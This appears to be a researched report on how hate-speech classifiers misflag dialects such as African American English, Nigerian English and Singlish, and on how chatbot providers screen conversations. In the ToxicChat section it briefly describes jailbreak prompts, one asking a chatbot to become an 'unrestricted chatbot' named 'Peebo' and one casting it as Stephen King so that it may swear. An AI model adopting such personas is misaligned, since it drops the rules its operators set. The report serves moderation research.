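Kim and colleagues found the opposite when they retrained the image-request filter NSFW-T on six varieties, but their dialect text was also artificial, so their result doesn't settle the question. *When Does Hate Transfer?* (2026) has a more suitable design. It compares classifiers trained on one language, on all the data from 14 languages, and on a balanced set with equal amounts from each. A similar experiment that used dialects of one language and measured false-positive rates would address misflagging directly.

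### What a fair test would look like

Researchers could build labelled training sets of 4,000 posts from each of ten places, about the size of NaijaHate's. They would use the same search methods and guidelines everywhere, keep the same proportion of hateful posts in each set, and hire annotators who speak the local variety. They could then combine the sets in different ways without labelling anything more. To test classifiers on Nigerian posts, for example, they would train the same language model on each of these:

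| Training set | Nigerian posts | Other posts |
|---|---|---|
| Single foreign place | 0 | 4,000 from the United States |
| Pooled, without Nigeria | 0 | about 444 from each of nine places |
| Pooled, with Nigeria | 400 | 400 from each of nine places |
| Local | 4,000 | 0 |

If the pooled set without Nigeria led to fewer misflags than the American set, diversity itself would be helping, because neither set contains Nigerian posts. If only the pooled set with Nigeria did better, the improvement would probably come from its 400 local examples. If the local set did much better than both pooled sets, a company serving Nigeria should spend its money on local data. Repeating the comparison for all ten places would show whether the answer depends on the variety, and repeating the training several times would show how much of any difference was due to chance.

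The test posts should be real posts from each place, labelled by several people who speak the local dialect and haven't seen any classifier's score. Annotators from elsewhere might mark a harmless local expression as abuse, and the test would then count a misflag as a correct detection.

Recall also has to be equal across the classifiers. The researchers would set each classifier's threshold so that it caught, say, 80% of the hateful posts in a given variety, using posts kept out of the final test, and then compare the shares of legitimate posts flagged. They should also report results with one threshold for everyone, since most sites don't know which dialect a user is writing in.

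Collecting posts by location may yield too little African American English (AAE), so AAE would need its own test set, with annotators who speak it.

An easier first attempt could reuse old data. Tonneau and colleagues worked out the author's country for 50,116 tweets in existing English hate-speech datasets. Researchers could train one classifier on tweets from a single country and another on an equal number from several countries. But the datasets define hate differently and don't record where the annotators were from, so a difference between the classifiers would be hard to interpret.

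### How many posts the test needs

Small tests can show large gaps between dialects where none exist. Sabadin and colleagues simulated a classifier with a true error rate of 10% in every dialect and recorded the average gap, in percentage points, between the highest and lowest measured error rates.

| Test cases per variety | 5 varieties | 10 varieties | 20 varieties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.9 | 9.2 | 11.1 |
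| 200 | 4.9 | 6.5 | 7.9 |
| 400 | 3.5 | 4.6 | 5.6 |
| 800 | 2.5 | 3.3 | 4.0 |

If a classifier misflags 10% of cases in each of ten dialects, and each rate is measured on 100 cases, the highest and lowest measured rates will still differ by about 9.2 points on average. Each measured rate has a standard error, or typical chance deviation, of √(0.1 × 0.9 / 100), which is 3 points, and the highest and lowest of ten such measurements are on average about 3.08 standard errors apart. A study that ranked the dialects on this evidence would therefore identify a worst-served community even though the classifier treats them all alike.

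Sabadin and colleagues recommend testing the gap by randomly shuffling the results among the varieties. If shuffling often produces a gap as large as the real one, the real one is weak evidence of unequal treatment. The usual method is a bootstrap, which resamples the data many times to estimate the uncertainty. It fails here because the gap is the highest value minus the lowest, so it can't be negative. In the simulations, the bootstrap's 95% intervals never included the true gap when it was zero, and included it only 64% to 76% of the time when it was 10 points.

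By one calculation, a test needs about 200 cases per variety to have an 80% chance of detecting that one variety has an error rate of 20% when the others have 10%. If that variety's rate is 15%, the test needs about 800. These numbers apply separately to legitimate and hateful posts, so 200 posts of both kinds combined would be too few.

For everyday posts, the test would have to be larger still. False-positive rates are often nearer 1% than 10%, and a rise from 1% to 2% would double the number of people wrongly flagged. For a simple comparison of two groups, with the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detection, the number of legitimate posts needed in each group is roughly

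*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two false-positive rates. With 1% and 2%, *n* is about 2,300. Comparing ten varieties at once would take more. Comparing two classifiers on the same posts usually takes fewer, because only the posts on which they disagree matter.

The researchers would also need enough hateful posts to set the thresholds. Measuring a recall of 80% to within 5 points takes about 250. Random sampling finds them slowly. For HateDay, Tonneau and colleagues drew 20,000 random tweets each from India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States, and at Kenya's rate of 0.2%, 20,000 tweets contain only about 40 hateful ones. NaijaHate's method of labelling the top-scoring tweets from ten different classifiers was far more efficient, since half of those tweets were hateful. But it finds only hate that at least one classifier already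 ranks highly, so it would overstate recall. Adding the hateful posts from a random sample would help to correct for this.

Ten varieties would require about 40,000 training posts, 23,000 legitimate test posts and perhaps 5,000 more to find the hateful ones. With three annotators per post, that comes to roughly 200,000 judgements, about twice as many as the four NaijaHate annotators made.

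## What else reduces misflagging?

Besides collecting text from more places, developers can change who labels the text, how the classifier learns from it, and which threshold or instructions apply to a particular user. Most of the measured gains are modest, and few studies report how much extra abuse gets through. Adding harmless examples that resemble abuse and building a classifier for one country both look promising. Instructing a language model to consider a particular country has made some models much worse, although it seems to be the easiest remedy.

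### Labels from five countries

Annotators judged African American English (AAE) less harshly when Sap and colleagues told them the dialect, so the choice of annotators might matter as much as the choice of text. Lee, Jung and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations*, asked people in Australia, Britain, Singapore, South Africa and the United States to label the same 1,580 English posts. Their dataset, CREHate, combines 980 posts from an older, mostly American collection with 600 from Reddit and YouTube, 150 from each country except the United States. Five people in each country labeled every post, and the majority decided that country's label.

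The labels from all five countries matched on only 56.2% of the posts. Labels from any two countries differed on an average of 21.2% of posts, ranging from 16.3% for Australia and Britain to 26.0% for Singapore and South Africa.

Much of this is ordinary disagreement between individuals. When the researchers ignored nationality and drew pairs of random five-person panels from the 25 people who had labelled each post, the panels disagreed on about 19% of posts. Nationality added only about two percentage points on average, but seven for Singapore and South Africa. This comparison may understate the effect of nationality, because the random panels mixed people from different countries.

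Two of the researchers looked for the likely causes of disagreement in 400 of the 692 disputed posts. Sarcasm was the most common, followed by annotators' own opinions on divisive topics, swearing, and posts that made little sense without background knowledge. Local annotators can supply background knowledge and may recognise more sarcasm, but they will still disagree about politics.

In one post from Singapore, the writer complains that "the attitude of Malays being 'holier than thou' is kinda sickening". The Australian and British panels labelled it hateful and the Singaporean panel didn't, so a classifier trained on the Australian labels would learn to flag something that Singaporeans apparently tolerate. But Malays are a minority in Singapore, and a panel of five Singaporeans might not include any, so it could overlook an insult to them, just as it could misread a minority's dialect.

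Annotators from other countries also miss abuse. The Australian panel judged a post containing "abbos", a slur for Aboriginal Australians, to be hateful, but the American and Singaporean panels did not. Changing the annotators can therefore increase or reduce the number of flags, depending on the post.

### Does the annotator's location matter more than the text's?

Lee and colleagues measured how often GPT-4's answers matched each country's labels, separately for the two groups of posts. They did not train classifiers on the different countries' labels, which would be the most direct test.

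| Labels from | Mostly American posts | Posts from the other four countries |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 82.1% | 78.2% |
| Britain | 80.7% | 77.9% |
| South Africa | 80.6% | 73.8% |
| Australia | 79.3% | 76.0% |
| Singapore | 75.3% | 73.5% |

On the mostly American posts, replacing American labels with Singaporean ones lowers GPT-4's accuracy by 6.8 points. Keeping the American labels but switching to posts from the other countries lowers it by 3.9 points. So where the annotators live seems to matter at least as much as where the posts come from. The comparison is rough, because the two groups of posts also came from different websites, and accuracy counts both misflags and missed abuse as errors.

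On posts where all five annotators in a country agreed, GPT-4 matched 95.3% of the American labels but only 87.1% of the Singaporean ones, so disagreement among the Singaporean annotators doesn't explain GPT-4's lower agreement with them.

A company probably needs both local text and local annotators. Foreign annotators can misread local posts, while local annotators working on foreign posts never see the local words the classifier must handle.

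### Adding harmless examples

A developer can also look for what a classifier misflags and train it on harmless examples of the same kind. Yee, Schoenauer Sebag and colleagues (2022), in *A Keyword Based Approach to Understanding the Overpenalization of Marginalized Groups*, tried this at Twitter. The company had trained a classifier for borderline abuse on about 515,000 labelled tweets and used it to decide which tweets not to recommend to people who didn't follow the author.

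The team trained a simple program to predict, from a tweet's words, whether the classifier would misflag it, and then examined the 350 words that most strongly predicted a misflag. These included "muslim" and "gay", several reclaimed slurs, and "racist", which people often use when they object to racism. The list also included "palestine" and "ethiopia", so the problem extended to discussion of particular places.

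Next, they added about 44,000 labelled tweets, more than four-fifths of them harmless, and retrained the classifier. It became better at ranking harmless tweets containing such words below abusive ones, without a large loss of overall performance.

This method needs no information about anyone's race or dialect, but it counts a flag as wrong only if most of the annotators labeled the tweet harmless. If the annotators misread a dialect in the same way as the classifier, the method will miss the error. It therefore works best with annotators who know the dialects.

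### Hiding the dialect from the classifier

The researchers behind *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* tried to stop a classifier from using dialect at all. Their system has three parts. An encoder turns a tweet into a list of numbers, a classifier uses the numbers to predict whether the tweet is abusive, and an "adversary" uses them to predict whether it is in AAE. The adversary and the other two parts train in turn. The encoder and classifier adjust their settings to minimise

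α × (error in predicting abuse) + (1 − α) × (penalty for revealing the dialect)

The penalty is smallest when the adversary's prediction is 50%, which is no better than chance. The researchers set α to 0.05, which gives the second term 19 times the weight of the first.

They tested the method on the 2017 and 2018 Twitter datasets and on 20,000 other AAE tweets, which they assumed were all harmless. The table shows the share of harmless AAE tweets that the classifier wrongly labelled offensive or abusive.

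| Training data | Test tweets | Ordinary training | Dialect hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 dataset | Same dataset | 20.9% | 17.7% |
| 2018 dataset | Other AAE tweets | 16.4% | 14.3% |
| 2017 dataset | Same dataset | 38.3% | 42.6% |
| 2017 dataset | Other AAE tweets | 23.7% | 24.3% |

The method removed about one misflag in seven with the 2018 data and none with the 2017 data. The rise from 38.3% to 42.6% with the 2017 data means little, because that test included only 49 harmless AAE tweets and the difference is about two tweets. The other 97% of the AAE tweets were labeled harmful. If the training data was similar, the classifier had hardly any harmless AAE to learn from, and hiding the dialect could not make up for that.

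Overall accuracy fell by about one point on each dataset. The researchers did not report how much more abuse in AAE the classifier missed, so some of the improvement may have come from flagging less. Further training made dialect harder to infer from the numbers, but it also sharply reduced the classifier's accuracy at detecting abuse.

Other automated debiasing methods have had similar problems. Classifiers still flag some dialects disproportionately after debiasing, and narrowing the gap between dialects doesn't always narrow the gap between Black and white authors. Garg and colleagues found that replacing sensitive words with more general ones can shift the bias instead of removing it.

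Halevy, Harris and colleagues had more success by combining several models (*Mitigating Racial Biases in Toxic Language Detection with an Equity-Based Ensemble Framework*, 2021). This improved fairness scores on every dataset they tried, with little loss of classification performance.

### Correcting the labels

Most debiasing methods leave the original labels in place, along with the annotators' mistakes.

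One alternative is to translate each African American English tweet labeled abusive into standard English and change its label if a classifier rates the translation harmless. In a small trial with translations by GPT-3, this reduced both dialect and racial bias. It is much cheaper than hiring new annotators, but the translation has to keep any insult or threat in the original. If it leaves one out, a correct label would be changed to a wrong one, and the retrained classifier would miss similar tweets.

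Poor labels also distort measurements of how much hate speech a remedy misses. In *Personalisation or Prejudice?*, Piot, Martín-Rodilla and Parapar (2026) examined samples of posts that were labelled hateful but that two of their retrained language models had not flagged. They doubted the original label in 74% of cases. One of the posts was "I hate racist people very much." A remedy that stopped flagging such sentences would appear to miss more hate even though it made fewer mistakes.

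### Separate thresholds for different dialects

An operator could instead leave the classifier unchanged and apply a higher threshold to posts in a dialect that it tends to misflag. A higher threshold would miss more abuse, but that may be acceptable for AAE, since one of the classifiers tested in 2019 missed far less abuse in AAE than in white-aligned English. The operator would first have to detect the dialect, and dialect detectors also make mistakes.

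In the earlier invented example, a higher threshold lowers a dialect's false-positive rate from 2% to 1% but raises its miss rate from 20% to 28%. If the detector recognises 80% of AAE posts, the false-positive rate falls only to 1.2% and the miss rate rises to about 26%. If AAE makes up 5% of all posts and the detector also wrongly labels 2% of other posts as AAE, about a third of the posts that get the higher threshold will not be in AAE. Abusers could also imitate AAE spelling to get the more lenient treatment.

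Privacy objections apply even to an accurate dialect detector. Yee and colleagues point out that people may not want a company to infer sensitive facts about them, and that such inferences can encourage stereotyping. They add that demographic data is sometimes needed to find unfair treatment. A company could limit the intrusion by using dialect estimates only in audits, without storing one for each user.

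European Union law may also restrict storing AAE scores. It generally prohibits companies from processing personal data that reveals racial or ethnic origin, with exceptions such as explicit consent, and an AAE score could count as such data because the dialect is so closely associated with one racial group. Setting thresholds by country would be less intrusive and might help with regional varieties, but it would not help AAE speakers, because most of the people they are compared with live in the same country.

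### Naming a country in the instructions

A developer can add a country to a language model's instructions. Lee and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether each post was hateful "in Singapore", and did the same for the other four countries. Naming Singapore slightly lowered GPT-4's agreement with Singaporean labels, from 74.7% to 73.3%, and naming the right country didn't noticeably improve agreement for the other four.

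Piot and colleagues used a stronger instruction, telling five openly available language models to "adopt the identity of someone from" a particular country and then judge English posts. All five did worse than when no country was named. The table gives the share of hateful posts that each model missed.

| Model | No country | With a country |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 32.4% | 71.4% |
| Mistral Nemo | 17.0% | 30.7% |
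| Gemma 3 | 54.1% | 75.1% |
| DeepSeek (small version) | 42.4% | 31.8% |
| Phi-4 mini | 7.7% | 6.1% |

DeepSeek and Phi-4 missed less hate but became less accurate overall, so they must have flagged more harmless posts. A rough calculation from the reported scores puts DeepSeek's false-positive rate at about 12% without a country and more than 40% with one. The same instruction had the opposite effect on Llama, whose false-positive rate fell from about 16% to 9% while it missed more than twice as much hate.

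Some of the changed answers may be reasonable, because people in different countries disagree about hate speech and Piot and colleagues used the same labels for every country. They also told the models whom to imitate rather than where the post's author came from. Telling a model that a post is in Nigerian English might work better.

Piot and colleagues partly reversed the drop in performance by retraining three of the models. They penalized a model whenever it answered correctly without a country but wrongly with one. Llama's average F1 with a country rose from 0.63 to 0.72, close to its original 0.74 without one. The share of hate it missed when imitating someone from Afghanistan fell from 66.7% to 33.1%. The other two models improved only slightly, if at all.

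This makes a model's answers more consistent, but it doesn't teach the model anything about Afghanistan. In samples from two retrained models, half of the remaining false positives used swear words or other negative language harmlessly. Another 14% quoted or referred to hate speech, and 11% contained slang, misspellings or other unfamiliar words. Examples of local speech could help with that last group.

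The results contrast with those for counterspeech, where instructions greatly reduced GPT-4's misflags with little increase in missed hate speech. Those instructions explained the difference between using hateful language and mentioning it, whereas naming a country explains nothing to the model.

### LionGuard, a classifier for Singapore

Singapore's government technology agency, GovTech, built a classifier for Singlish, the country's colloquial English, which mixes in Malay, Tamil and several kinds of Chinese. In *LionGuard*, Foo and Khoo (2024) describe collecting 138,000 comments from local forums and having three language models label them, using instructions that explained Singlish slang. The classifier was trained only on comments on which all three models agreed.

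The resulting classifier, LionGuard, was much better than general tools at ranking unsafe Singlish comments above safe ones. It scored 81.9% on a measure similar to average precision, compared with 67.5% for OpenAI's moderation service and 58.8% for Perspective. At a threshold of 0.5, however, it had lower precision than OpenAI's service (63% vs. 74%) but much higher recall (81% vs. 56%). For every 100 unsafe comments, LionGuard would catch 81 and wrongly flag about 48 safe ones, while OpenAI's service would catch 56 and wrongly flag about 20.

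A Singaporean site that switched to LionGuard at that threshold would therefore misflag more than twice as many comments. The better ranking suggests that a higher threshold could give LionGuard fewer misflags than OpenAI's service at the same recall, but Foo and Khoo did not report that comparison.

The researchers also hired 95 workers who understood Singlish to label 11,997 of the comments, with three workers per comment. All three agreed on whether a comment was safe only 52.9% of the time, and the workers tended to label more comments unsafe than the language models did. Using local annotators therefore doesn't automatically produce labels that reduce misflagging, because the annotators also need a shared idea of what counts as harmful.

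*LionGuard 2* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2025) describes the next version of LionGuard, which GovTech uses to screen text in government services. It was trained on only 26,207 texts, most of them local comments. Training on local comments alone gave an average F1 of 80.3%, compared with 45.3% for public English datasets alone and 81.5% for the two together. Some public datasets made the classifier worse, so the team dropped them. One was HateXplain, the American dataset that had also transferred poorly to Nigeria.

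LionGuard 2 also scored well on RabakBench, a set of 1,341 Singlish texts that Chua, Tan and colleagues (2025) present in *Lost in Localization*. The scores below for the other systems come from their tests.

| System | F1 on Singlish |
|---|---|
| LionGuard 2 | 88.1% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 81.7% |
| Qwen3Guard | 79.0% |
| AWS Bedrock Guardrails | 66.5% |
| Perspective | 37.8% |
| Flagging every text (calculated) | 86.7% |

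As the last row shows, a program that flagged everything would beat every system in the table except LionGuard 2, because about 77% of the benchmark's texts are unsafe. The scores therefore mostly measure how well a system catches harmful text and are little help in judging misflagging. LionGuard 2 also had an advantage, because the same three language models labelled both its training data and the benchmark.

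The benchmark includes some clear misflags. Singaporeans say "jump down MRT track" (the MRT is the city's metro) to express frustration, but Chua and colleagues found that most of the systems treated the phrase as a serious sign of self-harm. A local classifier could learn the usual meaning from examples, but it would still need to recognise the rare person who meant it literally.

### Do larger models close the gap?

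More capable models make fewer errors overall but may not be equally accurate for every country. GPT-4 matched the CREHate labels more often than GPT-3.5 did for all five countries. But the gap between the countries where it agreed most and least was six percentage points, compared with about three for GPT-3.5, because it had improved most on American labels and least on Singaporean ones.

On RabakBench, Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard did better on Singlish than most older general systems, though neither had special training for Singapore. One older model, WildGuard, scored 78.9%, almost the same as Qwen3Guard. Good general models may reduce the need for a separate classifier in every country. But RabakBench is mostly unsafe text, so its scores can't show whether the newer models also misflag less. On ordinary tweets, GPT-5.1 still flagged many harmless ones.

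Selvaganapathy and Nasim (2026), in *Confident, Calibrated, or Complicit*, compared language models that had ordinary safety training with versions that had very little. The models with ordinary safety training were more accurate (69.0% versus 64.1%) and changed their answers less when told to adopt a political identity. Both kinds of model had trouble with irony, and their accuracy varied considerably depending on which group was targeted.

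The models were also overconfident, so their confidence scores were a poor guide to whether they were right. This makes it harder to use human reviewers efficiently. If a site acted automatically on confident flags and sent only the doubtful ones to someone who knows the dialect, that person would never see many of the mistakes.

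## Do classifiers trained on social media work on chatbot conversations?

Classifiers trained on social media mostly don't work on chatbot conversations. When researchers ran four of them on real chatbot prompts in 2023, three missed more than three-quarters of the toxic prompts, and the fourth flagged almost everything. AI companies now screen conversations partly with language models they have trained or instructed to do so, so error rates measured on tweets don't directly apply to chatbots.

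### How AI companies screen conversations

A company can use a guard model to score a user's prompt before the chatbot answers and the reply before the user sees it. Misuse monitoring, which looks for breaches of the company's rules, can cover a whole conversation or all of an account's activity.

Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes the classifiers for its chatbot, Claude, as Claude models instructed or specially trained to detect particular types of breach. Several can run at once while the conversation continues. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) lists classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares files with known illegal ones.

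The mildest result of a flag is that the user gets no answer. Microsoft says its search engine, Bing, may withhold generated text, steer the user to another topic or switch to ordinary web search. OpenAI may also warn users, limit their access or close their accounts, according to its *Transparency & content moderation*.

When OpenAI's systems flag an account or conversation for possible violence, trained staff read it in context, including the surrounding conversation and the user's past behaviour. If they find a bannable offence, the company closes the account, may close the user's other accounts and tries to stop them from opening new ones. The user can appeal. OpenAI notifies the police when a conversation indicates an imminent and credible risk to other people. OpenAI said in an earlier statement, *Helping people when they need it most*, that it was not referring self-harm cases to the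 police, to respect users' privacy.

A reviewer who understands the user's dialect could correct a misflag before it leads to a ban. OpenAI says it trains reviewers in its policies and gets help from mental health and behavioural experts in difficult cases. It doesn't mention choosing reviewers who know the user's dialect, which Meta has begun to do for Arabic posts.

Companies are also under pressure to flag and report more. In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT account, human reviewers examined it, and the company banned it without telling the police. Eight months later, DW reports, the account's owner carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. In a letter to the Canadian government, Ann O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote that the company would refer the account to the police under its newer criteria, which allow for users who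 never mention a target, a method or a date. She also promised periodic reviews of the thresholds for detecting possible violence. Lower thresholds would also misflag more harmless users, and looser criteria would make decisions depend more on how reviewers interpret users' words.

Anthropic publishes figures on bans and appeals. The last row of the table is calculated from the others.

| | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
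|---|---|---|
| Accounts banned | 1.45 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 52,000 | 398,000 |
| Bans overturned on appeal | 1,700 | 42,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 3% | 11% |

Neither percentage is a false-positive rate. Only about one in 29 bans led to an appeal in the later period, and some wrongly banned people probably didn't appeal. The bans also cover every kind of breach, including using Claude from a country where Anthropic doesn't offer it. The rise in successful appeals could mean that Anthropic made more mistakes or that it became more willing to correct them.

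None of these OpenAI and Anthropic documents gives error rates by language or dialect. The cover letter to OpenAI's 2025 EU transparency report mentions safeguards against "erroneous or disproportionate outcomes" but not how often such outcomes occur. Microsoft says it tracks precision, recall and over-blocking for Bing. The EU's standard reporting spreadsheets have fields for the accuracy of automated moderation in each language, but the figure for English would combine British English, Nigerian English and African American English (AAE).

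On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine". Its search function now faces independent audits, risk assessments and data-access requirements (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*). An auditor could ask for false-positive rates by dialect, though perhaps only for conversations that use search.

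### The ToxicChat test

For *ToxicChat*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) collected prompts that people had typed into a public demo of Vicuna, an open-source chatbot, over two weeks in spring 2023. Four of the researchers labelled the prompts. To save work, they treated a prompt as harmless if Perspective scored it below about 0.04. In a trial on 720 prompts, this shortcut would have missed one of the 48 toxic ones. The finished dataset has 10,166 prompts, of which 7.1% are toxic.

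About a quarter of the toxic prompts are "jailbreaks", attempts to trick a chatbot into ignoring its rules. One, which contains no insult or swear word, asks Vicuna to pretend to be "an unrestricted chatbot named 'Peebo'" that can answer any question.

The researchers then tested four existing tools, which were trained mainly on social media and other online comments. OpenAI had also trained its moderation service on some of its own users' data.

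| Tool | Precision | Toxic prompts caught | Jailbreaks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation | 84.3% | 11.7% | 10.5% |
| Perspective | 90.9% | 2.7% | 1.2% |
| ToxDectRoberta | 75.9% | 22.4% | 8.1% |
| HateBERT | 6.3% | 77.3% | 60.5% |

The first three tools made few wrong flags because they flagged very little. Jailbreaks don't explain their poor recall. If a quarter of the toxic test prompts were jailbreaks, Perspective caught only about 3% of the others and OpenAI's service about 12%. Some of the shortfall comes from definitions, since the researchers counted several kinds of undesired content as toxic and Perspective wasn't built to find all of them. A lower threshold would also have caught more, because toxic prompts tended to score higher, but no threshold separated them well from non-toxic prompts.

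HateBERT, a version of BERT trained on posts from banned Reddit communities, had the opposite problem. If about 7% of the test prompts were toxic, its results imply that it flagged 88% of the harmless prompts and only 77% of the toxic ones, which is slightly worse than flagging prompts at random.

Lin and colleagues also trained the same language model, RoBERTa, on six older datasets and on half of ToxicChat, then tested each version on the other half. The last column is calculated from the precision.

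| Training data | Precision | Toxic prompts caught | Jailbreaks caught | Wrong flags per 100 right ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy's tweets | 22.6% | 15.9% | 7.9% | 342 |
| Jigsaw's online comments | 57.1% | 19.0% | 4.7% | 75 |
| ToxiGen (machine-written statements) | 20.4% | 61.3% | 80.0% | 390 |
| RealToxicityPrompts (web text) | 36.9% | 67.5% | 37.7% | 171 |
| ConvAbuse (talk with earlier chatbots) | 59.5% | 46.7% | 32.3% | 68 |
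| All six older datasets | 50.2% | 37.2% | 5.1% | 99 |
| ToxicChat | 75.9% | 68.7% | 83.5% | 32 |

The sixth older dataset consists of film reviews, and the classifier trained on it caught nothing.

A classifier trained on RealToxicityPrompts, which is web text, caught almost the same share of toxic prompts as one trained on ToxicChat, but it made more than five times as many wrong flags. Training on tweets led to lower recall and more wrong flags for every correct one.

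The combined dataset tests the effect of pooling data from different sources, but not from different places. A classifier trained on it did worse overall than one trained on ConvAbuse alone and caught very few jailbreaks. Training on ToxicChat's own examples worked much better than training on the combined dataset, but, as with NaijaHate, those examples shared annotators and guidelines with the test set.

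The test provides little evidence about dialect. More than 99% of the prompts are in English, and the researchers used an automatic language identifier to remove the rest. Such tools sometimes reject AAE as non-English. The Perspective shortcut could also have missed toxic prompts in varieties whose insults Perspective didn't detect. Nobody recorded where the users came from, and the dataset includes only the first message of each conversation.

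### Newer conversations and two detectors that disagree

*ToxicChat* covers two weeks on one chatbot. *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) contains 142,808 conversations from five commercial chatbots, dating from April 2023 to October 2025. Users had made them all public through share links. The conversations are in 95 languages, and 62% are in English and 18% in Japanese.

OpenAI's moderation service flagged 2.9% of users' messages in ShareChat as toxic. The corresponding figure for WildChat, an older collection from people who got free access to ChatGPT in return for their logs, is 6.05%. Both figures include messages flagged by mistake and leave out toxic messages that were missed. People in ShareChat chose which conversations to publish, and few would publish one that made them look bad, so the rate in private conversations could be higher than 2.9%. A higher rate would raise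 a classifier's precision.

The researchers also ran Detoxify, an open-source classifier trained on online comments. Its results were quite different.

| Chatbot | User messages flagged by OpenAI | User messages flagged by Detoxify | Replies flagged by OpenAI | Replies flagged by Detoxify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 2.8% | 4.1% | 2.9% | 1.4% |
| Perplexity | 1.3% | 2.8% | 1.8% | 0.5% |
| Grok | 4.0% | 5.2% | 6.3% | 3.7% |
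| Gemini | 3.8% | 4.3% | 3.7% | 1.3% |
| Claude | 2.7% | 5.6% | 3.1% | 6.4% |
| All | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.2% | 1.6% |

Detoxify flagged more of the users' messages than OpenAI's service did, but fewer of the replies from every chatbot except Claude. A stricter classifier would flag more of both, so the two tools must also differ in what kinds of text they flag. Language may explain part of the difference, since the researchers applied Detoxify only to languages it supports.

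Detoxify rated Claude's replies the most toxic of the five, while OpenAI's service rated them about average. Only 946 of the conversations were with Claude, so its figures are less certain. Still, an audit of dialect could reach opposite conclusions depending on which tool the auditor chose, and without human labels the auditor couldn't tell which tool was right.

Yan and colleagues also found that in conversations where the user's messages had higher toxicity scores, the replies tended to have higher scores too, with correlations between 0.45 and 0.66. They conclude that toxic users elicit toxic replies, but some of the correlation could have a more innocent cause. For example, a chatbot that translates an abusive letter for its recipient has to repeat the abuse.

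### Where chatbot messages differ from posts

Researchers have measured only some of the errors that follow from these differences. The others are predictions based on how classifiers learn. Examples below are invented unless a source is named.

If a chatbot user types "You useless idiot, I said PDF", a classifier trained on social media comments would probably flag it, although it insults a machine and not a person. That is a misflag unless the company's rules forbid insulting the chatbot. But these classifiers probably make more errors by missing hateful requests than by flagging legitimate messages. Lin and colleagues point out that people on social media mostly state their views, while chatbot users ask questions and give instructions. A polite request for a racist speech doesn't resemble the racist posts in the training data, so the classifier misses it.

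People also paste other people's text into chatbots. They may want a threatening message translated or a batch of angry comments summarized. Some use a chatbot to moderate a forum and deliberately send it the worst posts. These users are mentioning abusive language rather than using it, so the main risk is a misflag. Pasted text is probably harder to classify than the counterspeech that Gligorić and colleagues tested, because it repeats the abuse word for word instead of paraphrasing it. It may also be in a dialect that the user doesn't speak, so a classifier that overreacts to AAE would misflag both a pupil who writes in AAE and a teacher who asks about the pupil's message.

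Legitimate requests for fiction and research can contain abusive words. A novelist may want dialogue for a bigoted sheriff, and a historian may ask what a slur meant in 1920. A classifier that reacts to the words will misflag both. Training it to treat fiction as harmless would make it miss jailbreaks disguised as fiction. One such prompt in *ToxicChat* tells the chatbot that it is the horror writer Stephen King and may swear as much as it likes.

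AI companies are often looking for dangerous intent, and insults are a poor sign of it. Somebody planning an attack can ask polite, technical questions, which a hate-speech classifier will miss. But harmless slang can sound dangerous. "I'm finna kill this interview" is hopeful in AAE, and the Singaporean phrase about jumping onto the metro track expresses frustration. Harmless examples collected to correct a hate-speech classifier would mostly contain slurs and names of groups, so they would do little to prevent these misflags. A developer would need a new set of hard negatives that includes local expressions about death, weapons and drugs.

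The meaning of a message can depend on what the user wrote twenty messages earlier. OpenAI says that some risks become clear only over a long conversation or several conversations. A classifier that reads one message at a time misses those risks. It can also misflag a line such as "now make him angrier and use the word again" when earlier messages show that the user is writing a play.

Small error rates also add up when a classifier monitors whole accounts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a classifier misflags one harmless message in 10,000 and someone sends 1,000 harmless messages a year. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one misflag is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10%. For a dialect with twice the false-positive rate, it is about 18%.

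Errors caused by dialect are unlikely to be independent. A person who uses the same greeting or reclaimed slur every day may trigger the same mistake repeatedly. The misflags would then affect fewer people but more seriously, because OpenAI considers past or repeat violations when it chooses a penalty.

Finally, private conversations have no public geotags or replies from friends, so outsiders can't locate the writers of chatbot logs as they could on Twitter. There are also no bystanders to report abuse the classifier missed or notice that a harmless message has disappeared. The person who wrote the message may be the only one who knows, so misflags are more likely to go uncorrected. One advantage of having no audience is that a classifier trained on chatbot logs can't learn from biased user reports like those on Lee's neighbourhood network.

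### Do people write to chatbots in dialect?

If people switch to standard language when they talk to a machine, a chatbot's classifier will receive little dialect and misflag few dialect messages. The only direct count of dialect in chatbot conversations covers AAE. *Answering in the User's Variety* (Kou, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran detectors for several features of AAE grammar on the opening messages of 162,842 English conversations in WildChat, and detected a feature in 0.50% of them. A panel checked 13 of these hits and confirmed only three. Most of the false hits were creative-writing templates, computer code and names. Adjusting for these errors gives an estimate of about 0.12% (plausible range 0.04% to 0.25%).

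The true share of messages in AAE is probably higher. The detectors look for only a few features and ignore spelling and vocabulary. They don't count "my sister, who keep dragging me to the movies", because the detector for that verb form made too many mistakes on standard text. Kou and colleagues also left out messages that WildChat's records label as toxic. If classifiers misflag AAE, that step removed some of the messages the researchers were trying to count. The share would be small even if every AAE speaker wrote to ChatGPT as they write to friends, because WildChat's users live all over the world.

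The count therefore can't show whether AAE speakers avoid the dialect with chatbots. There are some signs that they avoid it with speech recognisers. *Code-Switching in End-to-End Automatic Speech Recognition* (2025) cites a 2022 study in which older African Americans changed how they spoke to recognisers that had not been trained on their dialect. But users have an immediate reason to switch when a speech recogniser fails, whereas a chatbot can usually answer a message typed in AAE.

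*Not Like Us, Hunty* (2025) reports that AAE speakers preferred a language model that wrote standard English to one that wrote AAE, and relied on it more. They found the model's AAE unnatural or disrespectful. Their preference is about how a model should write, so they may still use AAE when they write to it.

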